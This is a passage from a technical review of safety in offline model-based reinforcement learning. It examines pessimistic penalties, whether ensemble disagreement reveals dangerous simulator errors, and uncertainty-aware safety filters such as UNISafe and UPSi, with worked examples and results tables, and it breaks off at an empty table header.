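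Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can avoid this limit in general. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, they construct a problem in which the best policy spends at most about 0.2 percent of its discounted time outside the data. Any policy learned from the data alone can still earn at least 1.2 less in total than the best policy, which is more than the maximum reward for one step.

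The theorem also only compares the selected policy with π*, so it doesn't guarantee absolute safety. If every policy that the data cover spills sweets in 10 percent of runs, the selected policy may do the same and still satisfy the theorem. An absolute safety claim has to come from V_low(π̂) or the corresponding upper bound on risk. That bound might show that no available policy is safe enough, which is useful to know even if it leaves the designer with nothing to deploy.

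Both claims require the real system to be among the candidates at the start. A latent simulator doesn't meet this condition if its encoder discards a coordinate that determines failure, as in the example by Mootz and colleagues. All the candidates then omit the same danger, so the worst case over them omits it too.

### Staying close to the recorded policy

Restricting how far the new policy can move from the one that collected the data can also limit exploitation. Safe policy improvement means changing a policy with a guarantee that the new one is not substantially worse. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) proves such a guarantee for policies trained with a latent world model.

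In their example of the danger, the old policy almost never takes one action, so the model can wrongly predict a reward of 20 after that action with little effect on its average error. The best policy in the model then always takes that action.

The theorem limits the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for every action. If the largest ratio, D, is below 1/γ, the average prediction error on the old policy's data bounds the gap between simulated and real return for the new policy. The condition is needed because a ratio of D per step can grow to Dᵗ after t steps, while discounting multiplies the weight of step t by γᵗ. The sum of (γD)ᵗ over all steps is finite only if γD is below 1.

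For γ = 0.99, D has to stay below about 1.01, so an action with a probability of 50 percent can rise to at most 50.5 percent in one update, and an action that the old policy never takes can't enter the new one. The error allowance contains the factor 1/(1/D − γ), which grows from 100 for an unchanged policy to 199 for D = 1.005 and 926 for D = 1.009.

Raising an action's probability from 1 to 50 percent would take about 390 such updates. Delgrange and colleagues work in an online setting, where the agent can collect new data after each update and correct the model. A designer with one fixed dataset can't do this, so the main theorem covers only policies very close to the one that produced the data. Like the earlier bound on distances, the theorem also limits how much the latent dynamics can stretch distances.

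The practical algorithm discourages large changes but doesn't strictly prevent them. It performed well on 57 Atari games, but its policy was trained on real game transitions, not on data generated by the world model. A variant that trained the policy on imagined trajectories learned in several games, but its median score was below those of the comparison methods.

### The case against heavy pessimism

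Penalties can rule out harmless behaviour. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, point out that several plausible next states may all lead to similar futures. Two simulators might predict different positions for the sweets inside the bag but both predict that none will fall out. A penalty on their disagreement would needlessly discourage the motion.

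Guo and colleagues draw N possible transitions at each step and continue with the kth worst, so the designer can choose a level between the average and the worst case. This choice can hide rare dangers. Suppose 1 percent of the plausible transitions lead to a spill. With ten draws, the worst leads to a spill about 10 percent of the time, but the second worst does so only about 0.4 percent of the time.

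NEUBAY, the long-rollout method Ni and colleagues published in December 2025, goes further and uses no penalty. It treats its ensemble of simulators as a sample of the worlds that could have produced the data and trains a policy to maximize average return across them. The policy also has a memory, so it can adapt to how the real world responds.

They explain the advantage with a choice between two slot-machine arms. In the data, the first arm pays out half the time and the second is never pulled. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chooses the first arm, even if the second is much better. Without a penalty, the agent tries the second arm briefly and then keeps whichever pays more. If the second arm is worse, the agent loses little by trying it.

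NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, three by a statistically significant margin. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor or the data covered a moderate range of situations. But the best pessimistic model-based method averaged higher on all four benchmark groups, with 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL locomotion, 28.1 to 21.1 on Adroit (a robot hand that manipulates objects) and 64.9 to 28.8 on the AntMaze navigation tasks. The results show that a method can compete without a penalty, but they do not show that penalties generally reduce performance.

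Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY. The Adroit and AntMaze rows below leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
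| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly reduced the average return, but the comparison favours the version without a penalty because Ni and colleagues kept the other settings that had worked best for that version. The best λ also varied between datasets.

### Average return and rare failures

The slot-machine argument depends on mistakes doing little harm. Suppose nine of ten equally plausible simulators predict that an unfamiliar lift never spills, and the tenth predicts that it always does. The average risk is 10 percent, and an agent that maximizes average return will try the lift if the expected gain is large enough. Remembering a spill can help the agent avoid another, but it can't prevent the first one. Uehara and Sun make the same tradeoff in a Bayesian version of their algorithm. This version needs no explicit pessimism, but its guarantee holds only on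 average over the possible worlds.

A high average can also hide failures. A policy that scores 110 in 95 percent of runs and zero in the rest averages 104.5, which is higher than the average of a policy that scores 100 every time. Variation between training runs matters too, because a designer deploys only one trained policy. On the Walker2d medium dataset, NEUBAY had the highest average of all the methods compared, 106.4, but its standard deviation across six training runs was 23 points. VIPO, a penalized method, averaged 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8.

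Each NEUBAY score comes from 120 test episodes, 20 for each of the six training runs. Even if the episodes had been independent and none had contained a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5 percent. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

A penalty on reward isn't enough for that purpose, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for risk. Suppose one plan has a simulated return of 100 and a total u of 0.1, and a failure would reduce the return to zero. Its guaranteed return is 90, so an optimizer would choose it over a plan with a certain return of 85. The guarantee is correct, yet the first plan may fail in 10 percent of runs. The designer can prevent this by maximizing average reward and applying the pessimistic bound to the failure risk as a separate limit. Uncertainty about reward then carries no penalty,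 and no reward can justify exceeding the risk limit, but the limit is still only as reliable as u.

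## Does disagreement between models reveal the errors that matter?

Designers usually estimate the error term u in a pessimistic penalty from how much the models in an ensemble disagree. This works best when the simulator is wrong because data are missing. It fails when every model makes the same mistake. Even a perfect estimate of the simulator's error would not show which actions are dangerous.

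### What the spread measures

The networks in an ensemble usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. MOReL measures their disagreement by the largest distance between any two predictions, and other methods use the standard deviation. Training pulls the predictions towards the same answer where there is plenty of data, but where there is none, they depend more on the starting weights and tend to spread out.

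Suppose three networks predict how far inside the bag, in centimetres, the nearest sweet will be after a motion. A negative number means the sweet has fallen out.

| Motion | Three predictions | Largest gap | Real result | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lift, well recorded | 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 | 0.2 | 12 | 0 |
| Sideways pull, never recorded | 4, 9, 17 | 13 | 12 | 2 |
| Twist that all three get wrong | 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 | 0.2 | −3 | 15 |

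Disagreement correctly singles out the sideways pull as a motion the networks have learned little about. But it gives the twist the same score as the slow lift, even though the twist spills the sweets.

If the predictions are mᵢ, their average is m̄ and the real result is y, then

average of (mᵢ − y)² = (m̄ − y)² + average of (mᵢ − m̄)².

The left-hand side is the networks' average squared error, and disagreement measures only the last term. For the sideways pull, the equation gives 32.7 = 4 + 28.7, so disagreement accounts for 88 percent of the error. For the twist, it gives 225.007 = 225 + 0.007, so disagreement accounts for almost none. Adding more networks won't reveal a mistake they all make.

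### Why the networks make the same mistakes

The networks in an ensemble share their training data, their architecture and often their encoder. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that such an ensemble captures the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. That part appeared to be the larger one in the paper's experiments, but the ensemble still misses the uncertainty that comes from training on one particular dataset.

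Training can also bias all the networks in the same direction. *Position* (2025), which argues that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, tested an ensemble on artificial data. Regularization, which discourages networks from fitting complicated functions, had made the ensemble's predictions systematically wrong in one region. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low there, while its estimate of random noise rose. A penalty based on each network's predicted noise, like MOPO's, might therefore catch some shared errors that disagreement misses, but only where there are data to show that the predictions are wrong.

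Ensembles of critics can also lose their independence when every critic is trained towards one shared pessimistic target, which is common practice. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that this can turn the intended penalty into a bonus, and it did so in 221 of up to 1,000 small simulated problems. Critics with separate targets can't produce such a bonus.

### How well disagreement ranks errors in simple robots

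Disagreement has predicted errors best in simulators of joint positions and velocities. Lu and colleagues compared several uncertainty scores with real prediction errors on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They trained simulators on one dataset and tested them on others from the same robot, then repeated the comparison on replayed rollouts of their most exploitative policies. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the score ranks the errors in the correct order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

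| Uncertainty score | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploitative policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploitative policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between predictions | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

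The standard deviation here combines the spread among the predictions with each network's predicted noise. The last score, designed for latent simulators, measures how much the networks differ in the probability they assign to one sampled next state. It ranked errors poorly here.

The standard deviation was also good at detecting error spikes. Given a random spike and a random ordinary step, it scored the spike higher about 90 percent of the time when spikes were defined as the worst 10 percent of errors, and 93 percent of the time when they were defined as the worst 1 percent. But because the worst 1 percent are so rare, they made up only about a quarter of the flagged steps, averaged over alarm thresholds. The score was less good at detecting distance from the training data (79 percent for the most distant tenth), partly because the networks can predict some unfamiliar situations correctly.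 That is useful for planning, since a penalty on distance alone would rule those situations out.

On HalfCheetah, however, the ranking was much weaker on the exploitative policies, the ones a penalty has to catch. Even 0.61 may be too high an estimate for a penalized optimizer. Lu and colleagues trained these policies without a penalty, so nothing steered them towards errors on which the networks agreed.

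A good ranking isn't enough for a certificate either. If u were exactly half the true error everywhere, the rank correlation would be 1, but the lower bound on return could still be false.

### Falling disagreement, growing error

Simulators that learn from images have to predict a latent state, and disagreement between models can then fail to track accumulated error. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the Recurrent State Space Model, the world model in the widely used Dreamer agents. They trained agents on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. They ran each task with five random seeds and tested two versions of the model, one with continuous latent variables and one with categorical ones.

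They trained five networks alongside each world model to predict the next latent state, and measured disagreement by how far the networks' predicted distributions differed. For each run, they chose ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as examples of familiar situations and ten with the highest as examples of unfamiliar ones. They ran the policy inside the world model ten times from each state, for 50 steps each time. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions, and a physics engine carried out the same actions to show where the body would really have gone.

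When predictions started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, where it stayed low throughout. The physical error kept growing in both cases. When the model received real observations and predicted only one step at a time, its predictions from familiar states remained accurate, so a poor decoder can't explain the growing error.

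Some fall in disagreement from the unfamiliar states was to be expected, because Berger and colleagues had selected those states for their high disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The familiar states are better evidence, because the same effect should have made their disagreement rise, and it did not.

Imagined rollouts also overestimated the reward at each step, compared with the same actions in the physics engine. No critic was involved, so the error came from the model rather than from a value estimate. Exploitation may have contributed, since the policies were trained in these simulators, but a simulator that overestimates reward for every policy would produce the same result. Not all latent simulators are optimistic. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) describes a driving model that tended to overestimate how often collisions and road departures occur.

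### An attractor in the latent space

Berger and colleagues propose that the latent dynamics contain an attractor, a region towards which rollouts drift from many different starting points. The attractor consists of well-recorded situations, where the five networks agree. For example, when a simulated runner stumbles into a posture that the data barely cover, the model predicts a return to its normal stride. From there the networks agree on each next step, and their predictions may even be correct for a runner in that stride, but the real runner has fallen.

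In tasks that reward every step, well-recorded situations often come from successful behaviour, which would explain the excess reward. In the bag task, an attractor made of safe recordings could have the same effect as the false twist by returning an imagined bag from a doomed state to a safe one.

The evidence for this mechanism is visual, and it is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch between disagreement and physical error that the mechanism would explain. For the best training run on each task, Berger and colleagues compressed the latent states to two dimensions and drew arrows showing the average movement at each point. Rollouts from unfamiliar states merged into the main streams of arrows, whereas an ensemble trained on joint positions became unstable and its uncertainty remained high. Compressing states to two dimensions can make distant ones look close together, and the researchers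 describe these results as "observations rather than definitive findings".

Other latent simulators do not clearly show an attractor. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that use a fixed image encoder to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it. The networks' disagreement rose steadily over 50 imagined steps instead of falling. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, saw predictions move towards the training data in a similar type of model, but they did not meet all of the study's preset criteria for an attractor.

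Even a real attractor would not necessarily invalidate MOPO's lower bound, because the bound adds up the penalty over the whole rollout. If the networks disagree sharply when the imagined runner stumbles, that disagreement still counts after the runner recovers. But the bound fails if the networks agree on the false recovery. To check this, someone would have to replay each predicted step separately in the physics engine, as Lu and colleagues did for simpler robots.

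### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

A robot can predict its next position with little uncertainty and still be about to hit something. Suppose one path passes an obstacle with a predicted clearance of 50 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a clearance of 1 centimetre and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a collision is less than one in a million on the first path and 16 percent on the second. A penalty on uncertainty alone favours the second path, because its standard deviation is ten times smaller.

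*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested this problem with a simulated robot that crosses a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot senses its surroundings with 32 laser beams. At each step, a planner compares 50 action sequences of ten steps and chooses the one with the lowest sum of the predicted distance to the goal, a small penalty for large actions, and λ times a risk score. The experiment kept the same model and planner and changed only the risk score. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

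| Risk score | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past outcomes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The correlation between model disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11 across about 50,000 visited states. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang argues that this is because the model can predict a moving obstacle well once the robot has seen it, while disagreement is higher in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore choose a narrow gap that the model can predict accurately over open space.

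The three successful scores use information about failure that disagreement lacks. The collision predictor was trained on about 50,000 examples labeled by whether a crash followed. The two distance-based scores compare the planned path with the obstacles the robot currently observes. A collision is almost defined by distance, so distance's near-perfect result is unsurprising. All three scores still depend on the simulator to predict where the robot will be, and a planner can exploit errors in that prediction.

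### How far one arena supports the general claim

The rise from 26 to 34 percent is 16 extra collisions in 200 runs. Wang doesn't report a significance test. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. But both conditions used the same layouts, so the proper test is a paired one, which could give a stronger or weaker result. The experiment is better evidence that the penalty failed to help than that it caused harm. The advantage of the trained collision predictor over model uncertainty, 14 against 34 percent, is far too large to be due to chance.

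The cost function limits the conclusion further. With λ at zero, nothing in it discourages collisions, so the experiment tests disagreement as a replacement for a measure of danger. MOPO instead uses its penalty to correct a predicted reward that can already account for failure. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from adding an uncertainty penalty to a planner that has an explicit collision cost.

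Wang also reports tests with other planners, amounts of data and types of input, as well as a pendulum task without collisions, but these measure only whether a more accurate model leads to better planning. The evidence on whether an uncertainty penalty makes a robot safer comes from a single arena with hidden obstacle motion and abrupt failures. Wang limits the claim to settings of this kind and expects such penalties to behave more sensibly where the robot can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth.

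The argument applies beyond the experiment. No theorem guarantees that a simulator is less certain closer to failure, so a designer has to check whether this holds in each application.

### Three jobs for disagreement

Designers use disagreement between models to flag new inputs, track error along a rollout and predict danger. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Disagreement can flag a new input only if the networks use the part of the input that changed. When Khan and Šiljak changed only the lighting, disagreement rose by 13 percent although the physics was the same. When they made the floor slippery, the physical error of one-step predictions grew 2.8-fold, but disagreement fell by 23 percent. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. The images contained evidence of the change, since a separate classifier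 could often detect it. But the training data had only one level of friction, and the networks had learned to predict without using the block's motion. Removing that motion from the input barely changed prediction error, even in the fully trained public version of the model. More varied starting weights would not make the networks use it. Khan and Šiljak trained their three networks for only about 5 percent as many steps as the public model, so the exact alarm rates might differ in a better ensemble.

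Disagreement between models can also fail to reveal errors when the actions are unfamiliar. In Vakalis's comparison, the correlation between disagreement and error in the predicted image features was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy and 0.03 when they were random. In two other model families, disagreement still correlated with error (0.78 and 0.42) over a mix of familiar and unfamiliar situations.

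Tracking error along a rollout is harder, because the disagreement score at each step depends only on the current predicted state and action. In the block-pushing task, its correlation with physical error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after 15. Pooling all the steps hides this decline, because disagreement and error both grow with time. A step counter ranked the pooled errors just as well. A designer should therefore compare predictions at the same depth in the rollout. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) does this for a learned trust score that falls as a rollout becomes less reliable. Dropping the least trusted fifth of the steps at each depth removed 11 percent of the error. A one-step doubt score removed 6.8 percent, and depth alone removed none.

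Even an imperfect ranking can improve training. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, discarded imagined rollouts in which at least a quarter of the steps had unusually high disagreement for their depth. Together with a bonus for exploring uncertain situations, this raised the average reward in a driving simulator from 375 to 476. Filtering alone also beat the baseline. But the full method did not make driving safer. Its crash intensity was 3,064, compared with 2,449 for the baseline, though the agent also drove further (502 metres against 391), so crash intensity per metre was about the same.

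Predicting danger requires information about failure, such as the labeled spills in the bag task or a measured distance to an obstacle. Disagreement can then help decide how much margin to leave. A clearance of 1 centimetre is enough if the error is at most a millimetre, but not if it could be 2 centimetres. Wang recommends testing any risk score against real outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if it ranks a dangerous state above a safe one less than 65 percent of the time. Disagreement ranked them correctly 60 percent of the time in the arena, so it would have failed. A score that passes can still be unreliable, because a planner that optimizes against it can reach states that the test never included.

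## Does it help to treat uncertain regions as unsafe?

A pessimistic penalty discourages uncertain actions, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. A designer can instead forbid any action whose outcome the simulator can't predict reliably. Two recent filters do this, one for robots that see through cameras and one for simpler systems whose state the designer can measure. Both prevented failures that earlier filters let through, but they also overrode far more actions. Neither stops an optimizer from exploiting an error that every model in the ensemble shares.

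### A second way to fail

Seo and colleagues built the first of these filters, UNISafe, on the latent filter used for the bag of sweets. They trained the world model, froze it, and then trained five small networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Each network predicts an average and a spread, and the spread represents real randomness.

The uncertainty score u is the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the entropy, or spread, of the networks' pooled prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It measures how much the networks disagree relative to the randomness they predict. Suppose two networks predict mean positions one centimetre apart. If each predicts a standard deviation of 0.25 centimetres, u is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each predicts a standard deviation of one centimetre, u is only 0.12, because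 their predictions largely overlap.

UNISafe adds u to the latent state as an extra coordinate and defines a second failure set, which contains every transition with u above a threshold ε. The combined margin is

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where l(z) is the old margin from the failure classifier and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier sees a failure or the networks disagree too much. The rest of the method stays the same. The safety Bellman equation carries the new margin backwards through imagined futures, so a state gets a negative value if every course of action leads to a known failure or into uncertain territory.

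In the four-state example of the bag, the simulator wrongly predicts that a quick twist rescues the sliding sweets. Let κ = 2 and ε = 0.5, and let u be 1 for the twist and 0 for every other motion. The state after the twist then has a margin of 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, the same as a spill. The values of Sliding and Lifted are again −0.8 and −0.62, as with a correct simulator, and the filter blocks the lift. But if the networks all make the same wrong prediction about the twist, u is 0, both values are 1 again, and the filter allows the lift.

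The score has to apply to the transition, not just the state it leads to. In the earlier example of a car that the simulator moves out of a forbidden region, the car lands in a familiar place, and only the jump is unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues compared UNISafe with a detector that checks only whether the predicted state resembles the training data. The filter rated 44 percent of truly unsafe states as safe with that detector, and 5 percent with UNISafe.

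### A guarantee about false alarms

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories. They treated each trajectory as a single case because the steps within it depend on each other. For the block-stacking game Jenga, they calculated the 90th percentile of u within each of 30 trajectories and set ε to the 28th smallest of these values.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the held-out ones, there is at least a 90 percent chance that u will be no higher than ε on at least 90 percent of its steps. Together, these two rates allow false alarms on up to 19 percent of familiar steps on average. With only 30 held-out trajectories, the first rate also varies depending on which trajectories are drawn, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

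The calibration guarantee does not limit how many hazards the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no examples of unfamiliar transitions. For example, an ensemble of five identical networks always has a score of zero, so calibration sets ε to zero and no step exceeds it. The filter satisfies the guarantee without detecting anything.

An alarm doesn't reliably indicate an unfamiliar transition either, although Seo and colleagues interpret it that way. If one transition in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags all of these and 5 percent of the familiar ones, 98 percent of its alarms are false. The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how often the robot encounters unfamiliar transitions, which conformal prediction doesn't estimate.

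The threshold can strongly affect how many hazards the filter misses. In one car test, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures, so the filter could recognize the forbidden region only by its uncertainty. With the calibrated threshold, the filter rated 5 percent of unsafe states as safe and rejected 7 percent of safe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states rated as safe to 56 percent. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced that share only slightly, while the filter rejected 15 percent of safe states. The designer could check these error rates only because the car's exact safe set was known.

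### The benefit fades as the data improve

Another car test shows when the extra failure set helps. The car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the map. The training data contained 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered a state from which a crash was unavoidable, plus a varying number of random trajectories, some of which entered such states. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe states rated correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

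| Random trajectories | Share of data showing failure | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

UNISafe was much better when the data contained few failures, but it made no difference once there were 500 random trajectories. This fits its purpose of making up for missing data. For the bag of sweets, recording more spills would be the more direct remedy. The filter's advantage with sparse data matters more on a road or in a hospital, where nobody can record hundreds of failures on purpose.

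Both filters were also better at detecting danger than at escaping it. With 50 random trajectories, Seo and colleagues started the car from 181 states in which it was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it. The fallback policy avoided a crash in 82 percent of these cases with UNISafe and 63 percent with the plain filter.

Uncertain regions aren't always unsafe. In this task, the car could safely drive off the edge of the map, where the simulator had no data. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, because otherwise the filter would have classified a successful escape as a failure. Designers usually can't make that exception for a robot that sees only camera images.

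### What refusal costs

Seo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of refusing uncertain actions in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. They trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories from the task policy and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions. A trial counted as unfinished if time ran out before the arm succeeded or failed.

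| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| CQL variant | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2.3% |
| COMBO variant | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |
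| UNISafe with largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 38.7% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, a difference far too large to be due to chance in 1,000 trials. But it overrode five times as many steps. Successes rose by four percentage points and unfinished trials by seven, so much of the reduction in failures came from replacing them with timeouts. That is a good trade if a fallen block is much worse than a delay.

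For this task, the limit on false alarms allows alarms on just under 10 percent of familiar steps, but it doesn't cap how often UNISafe intervenes. UNISafe overrode 37.7 percent of steps because it also blocks actions that merely lead towards a known failure or an uncertain region, and because a filtered run can differ from the recorded ones.

The version that uses total uncertainty doesn't separate disagreement from ordinary randomness. It had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, though the difference could be due to chance. But it left 28 percent of trials unfinished and completed fewer than the policy with no filter. Much of the uncertainty it treated as unsafe was probably ordinary randomness, which more data would not remove.

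Like COMBO, CQL (Conservative Q-Learning) lowers the critic's values for unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't use imagined transitions. In a safety filter, lowering these values shifts the cutoff between safe and unsafe states, so Seo and colleagues had to choose a new one from held-out data. The COMBO variant overrode the policy on more than half of all steps and still failed as often as the unfiltered policy, so frequent overrides don't show that a filter blocks the right actions.

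The downside of treating uncertain regions as unsafe also depends on the task policy. The next table adds an imitation policy, trained on 200 safe demonstrations, and LOMPO, which trains a policy offline in a latent simulator and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward. In the harder version of the task, the blocks varied in size, weight and friction.

| Task policy | Blocks | Failure, no filter | Failure, plain filter | Failure, UNISafe | Unfinished, no filter | Unfinished, UNISafe |
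|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Standard | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Imitation | Standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| LOMPO | Standard | 63% | – | 26% | 1% | 33% |
| Dreamer | Varied | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation | Varied | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |
| LOMPO | Varied | 95% | – | 36% | 0% | 23% |

With the imitation policy, the plain filter was worse than no filter. The filter's training data came from the Dreamer policy, so it covered less of the imitation policy's behavior. UNISafe reduced failures for every policy, but it left up to a third of trials unfinished.

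The LOMPO rows compare penalizing uncertain regions with prohibiting them. LOMPO's training penalized the same kind of disagreement score that UNISafe uses, but its policy still failed in 63 percent of trials before Seo and colleagues added the filter. They conclude that a soft penalty isn't enough for safety. However, the policy was also poor at the task, with a success rate of 36 percent, so the soft penalty may not be the main reason for its failures.

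### Replaying the failures of a Jenga player

For the test on a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 Jenga trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. They then replayed the actions from 50 recorded collapses with a filter that could step in. The tower fell in 82 percent of replays with the plain latent filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe, even though the plain filter had a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair. UNISafe overrode 19 percent of the steps, compared with 8 percent for the plain filter.

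With four collapses in 50 replays, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 percent, still far below 82 percent. But the replayed actions were fixed in advance, so they couldn't adapt after the filter intervened. Like the earlier test with the bag, this one measures protection against a policy that ignores the filter. It also can't measure how often the filter prevents a task from being finished, because the recorded actions would have failed anyway.

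Even the fallback policy's action may be unfamiliar to the simulator, so Seo and colleagues add a rule that stops the arm and calls for a person if that action's u is above ε. When they changed the colour of the target block, u stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When they changed the scene more drastically, the arm stopped. Stopping is sensible for an arm next to a wooden tower, but a car on a motorway can't stop whenever it encounters something new to its simulator.

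### Planning only where the ensemble is certain

The other filter, UPSi, comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026). It is a predictive safety filter like Wabersich and Zeilinger's, which accepts an action only if it can begin a safe plan that ends in a terminal set. UPSi also requires the whole plan to stay in a region where the ensemble is certain.

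UPSi measures certainty as

predicted noise variance / (predicted noise variance + variance of the networks' predictions),

averaged over the coordinates of the state. If the networks expect noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and their predictions differ by 0.3, the result is 0.92. If the predictions differ by 0.5, it is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the first situation belongs to the certain set and the second doesn't.

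Within this set, the filter predicts a region for each future step instead of a single state. The region is an ellipsoid, an oval with as many dimensions as the state. It starts as a point because the current state is known. At each step, the filter moves the centre to the ensemble's average prediction, stretches the ellipsoid as the dynamics would, and enlarges it to account for random noise and the error from approximating the dynamics as linear. The filter accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid avoids all failures and stays in the certain set, and the last one lies in the terminal set.

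The main theorem states that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach under the planned actions. It rests on these assumptions about the certain set and the system:

- The ensemble's average prediction has negligible bias.
- No network underestimates the real noise, and that noise has a known limit.
- The dynamics, the noise and the certainty measure change smoothly, at rates that the designer can bound.

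To show that the filter will always find another safe plan, Frauenknecht and colleagues also assume that there is a safe controller to start from, that the simulator never gets worse as data accumulate, and that the ellipsoids don't grow when the filter replans. If all of this holds and a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step and the system never violates its constraints.

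The certain set is defined only by how much the networks disagree, but the theorem requires their predictions to be accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues connect the two by observing that uncertainty correlates with accuracy when the networks have enough capacity. Even a strong correlation allows exceptions. If the networks agree on the false twist, the certainty measure is close to 1 and the assumption of negligible bias is false.

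Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the ellipsoids on Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained an accurate ensemble and ran the true system 100,000 times from one starting state under a fixed plan. The ellipsoids contained the resulting trajectories, as the theorem predicts. They did not search for a plan on which the ensemble was wrong, so the experiment tests the theorem's mathematics more than its assumptions.

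### The version that actually ran

The filter in the main experiments drops several parts of the theory, which Frauenknecht and colleagues say breaks the formal guarantees. The most important change is that it adds the variances of the errors from each step instead of the distances. If noise can move the cart by up to 1 centimetre per step, and the dynamics neither stretch nor shrink errors, the cart can be up to 15 centimetres from its predicted position after 15 steps. An ellipsoid that contains every outcome has to extend that far, but the simplified filter's ellipsoid extends only about 4 centimetres (√15).

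This works well for random noise, because independent errors mostly cancel out, but errors selected by a search may not. If a plan looks good because the simulator is slightly too optimistic at every step, all 15 errors can be in the same direction.

The simplified filter also requires only the centre of each ellipsoid to be in the certain set. When no plan satisfies every constraint, it allows violations but penalizes them heavily. If it finds no plan at all, it follows the last valid plan, and when that runs out, it applies the agent's action unfiltered.

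The experiments used three simulated systems, with eight training runs on each. The agent learned through model-based policy optimization, a standard method that trains the policy on rollouts from the ensemble. The comparison filter, XMPSC, also plans with an ensemble but has no certainty requirement. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest result across training runs.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
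|---|---|---|---|
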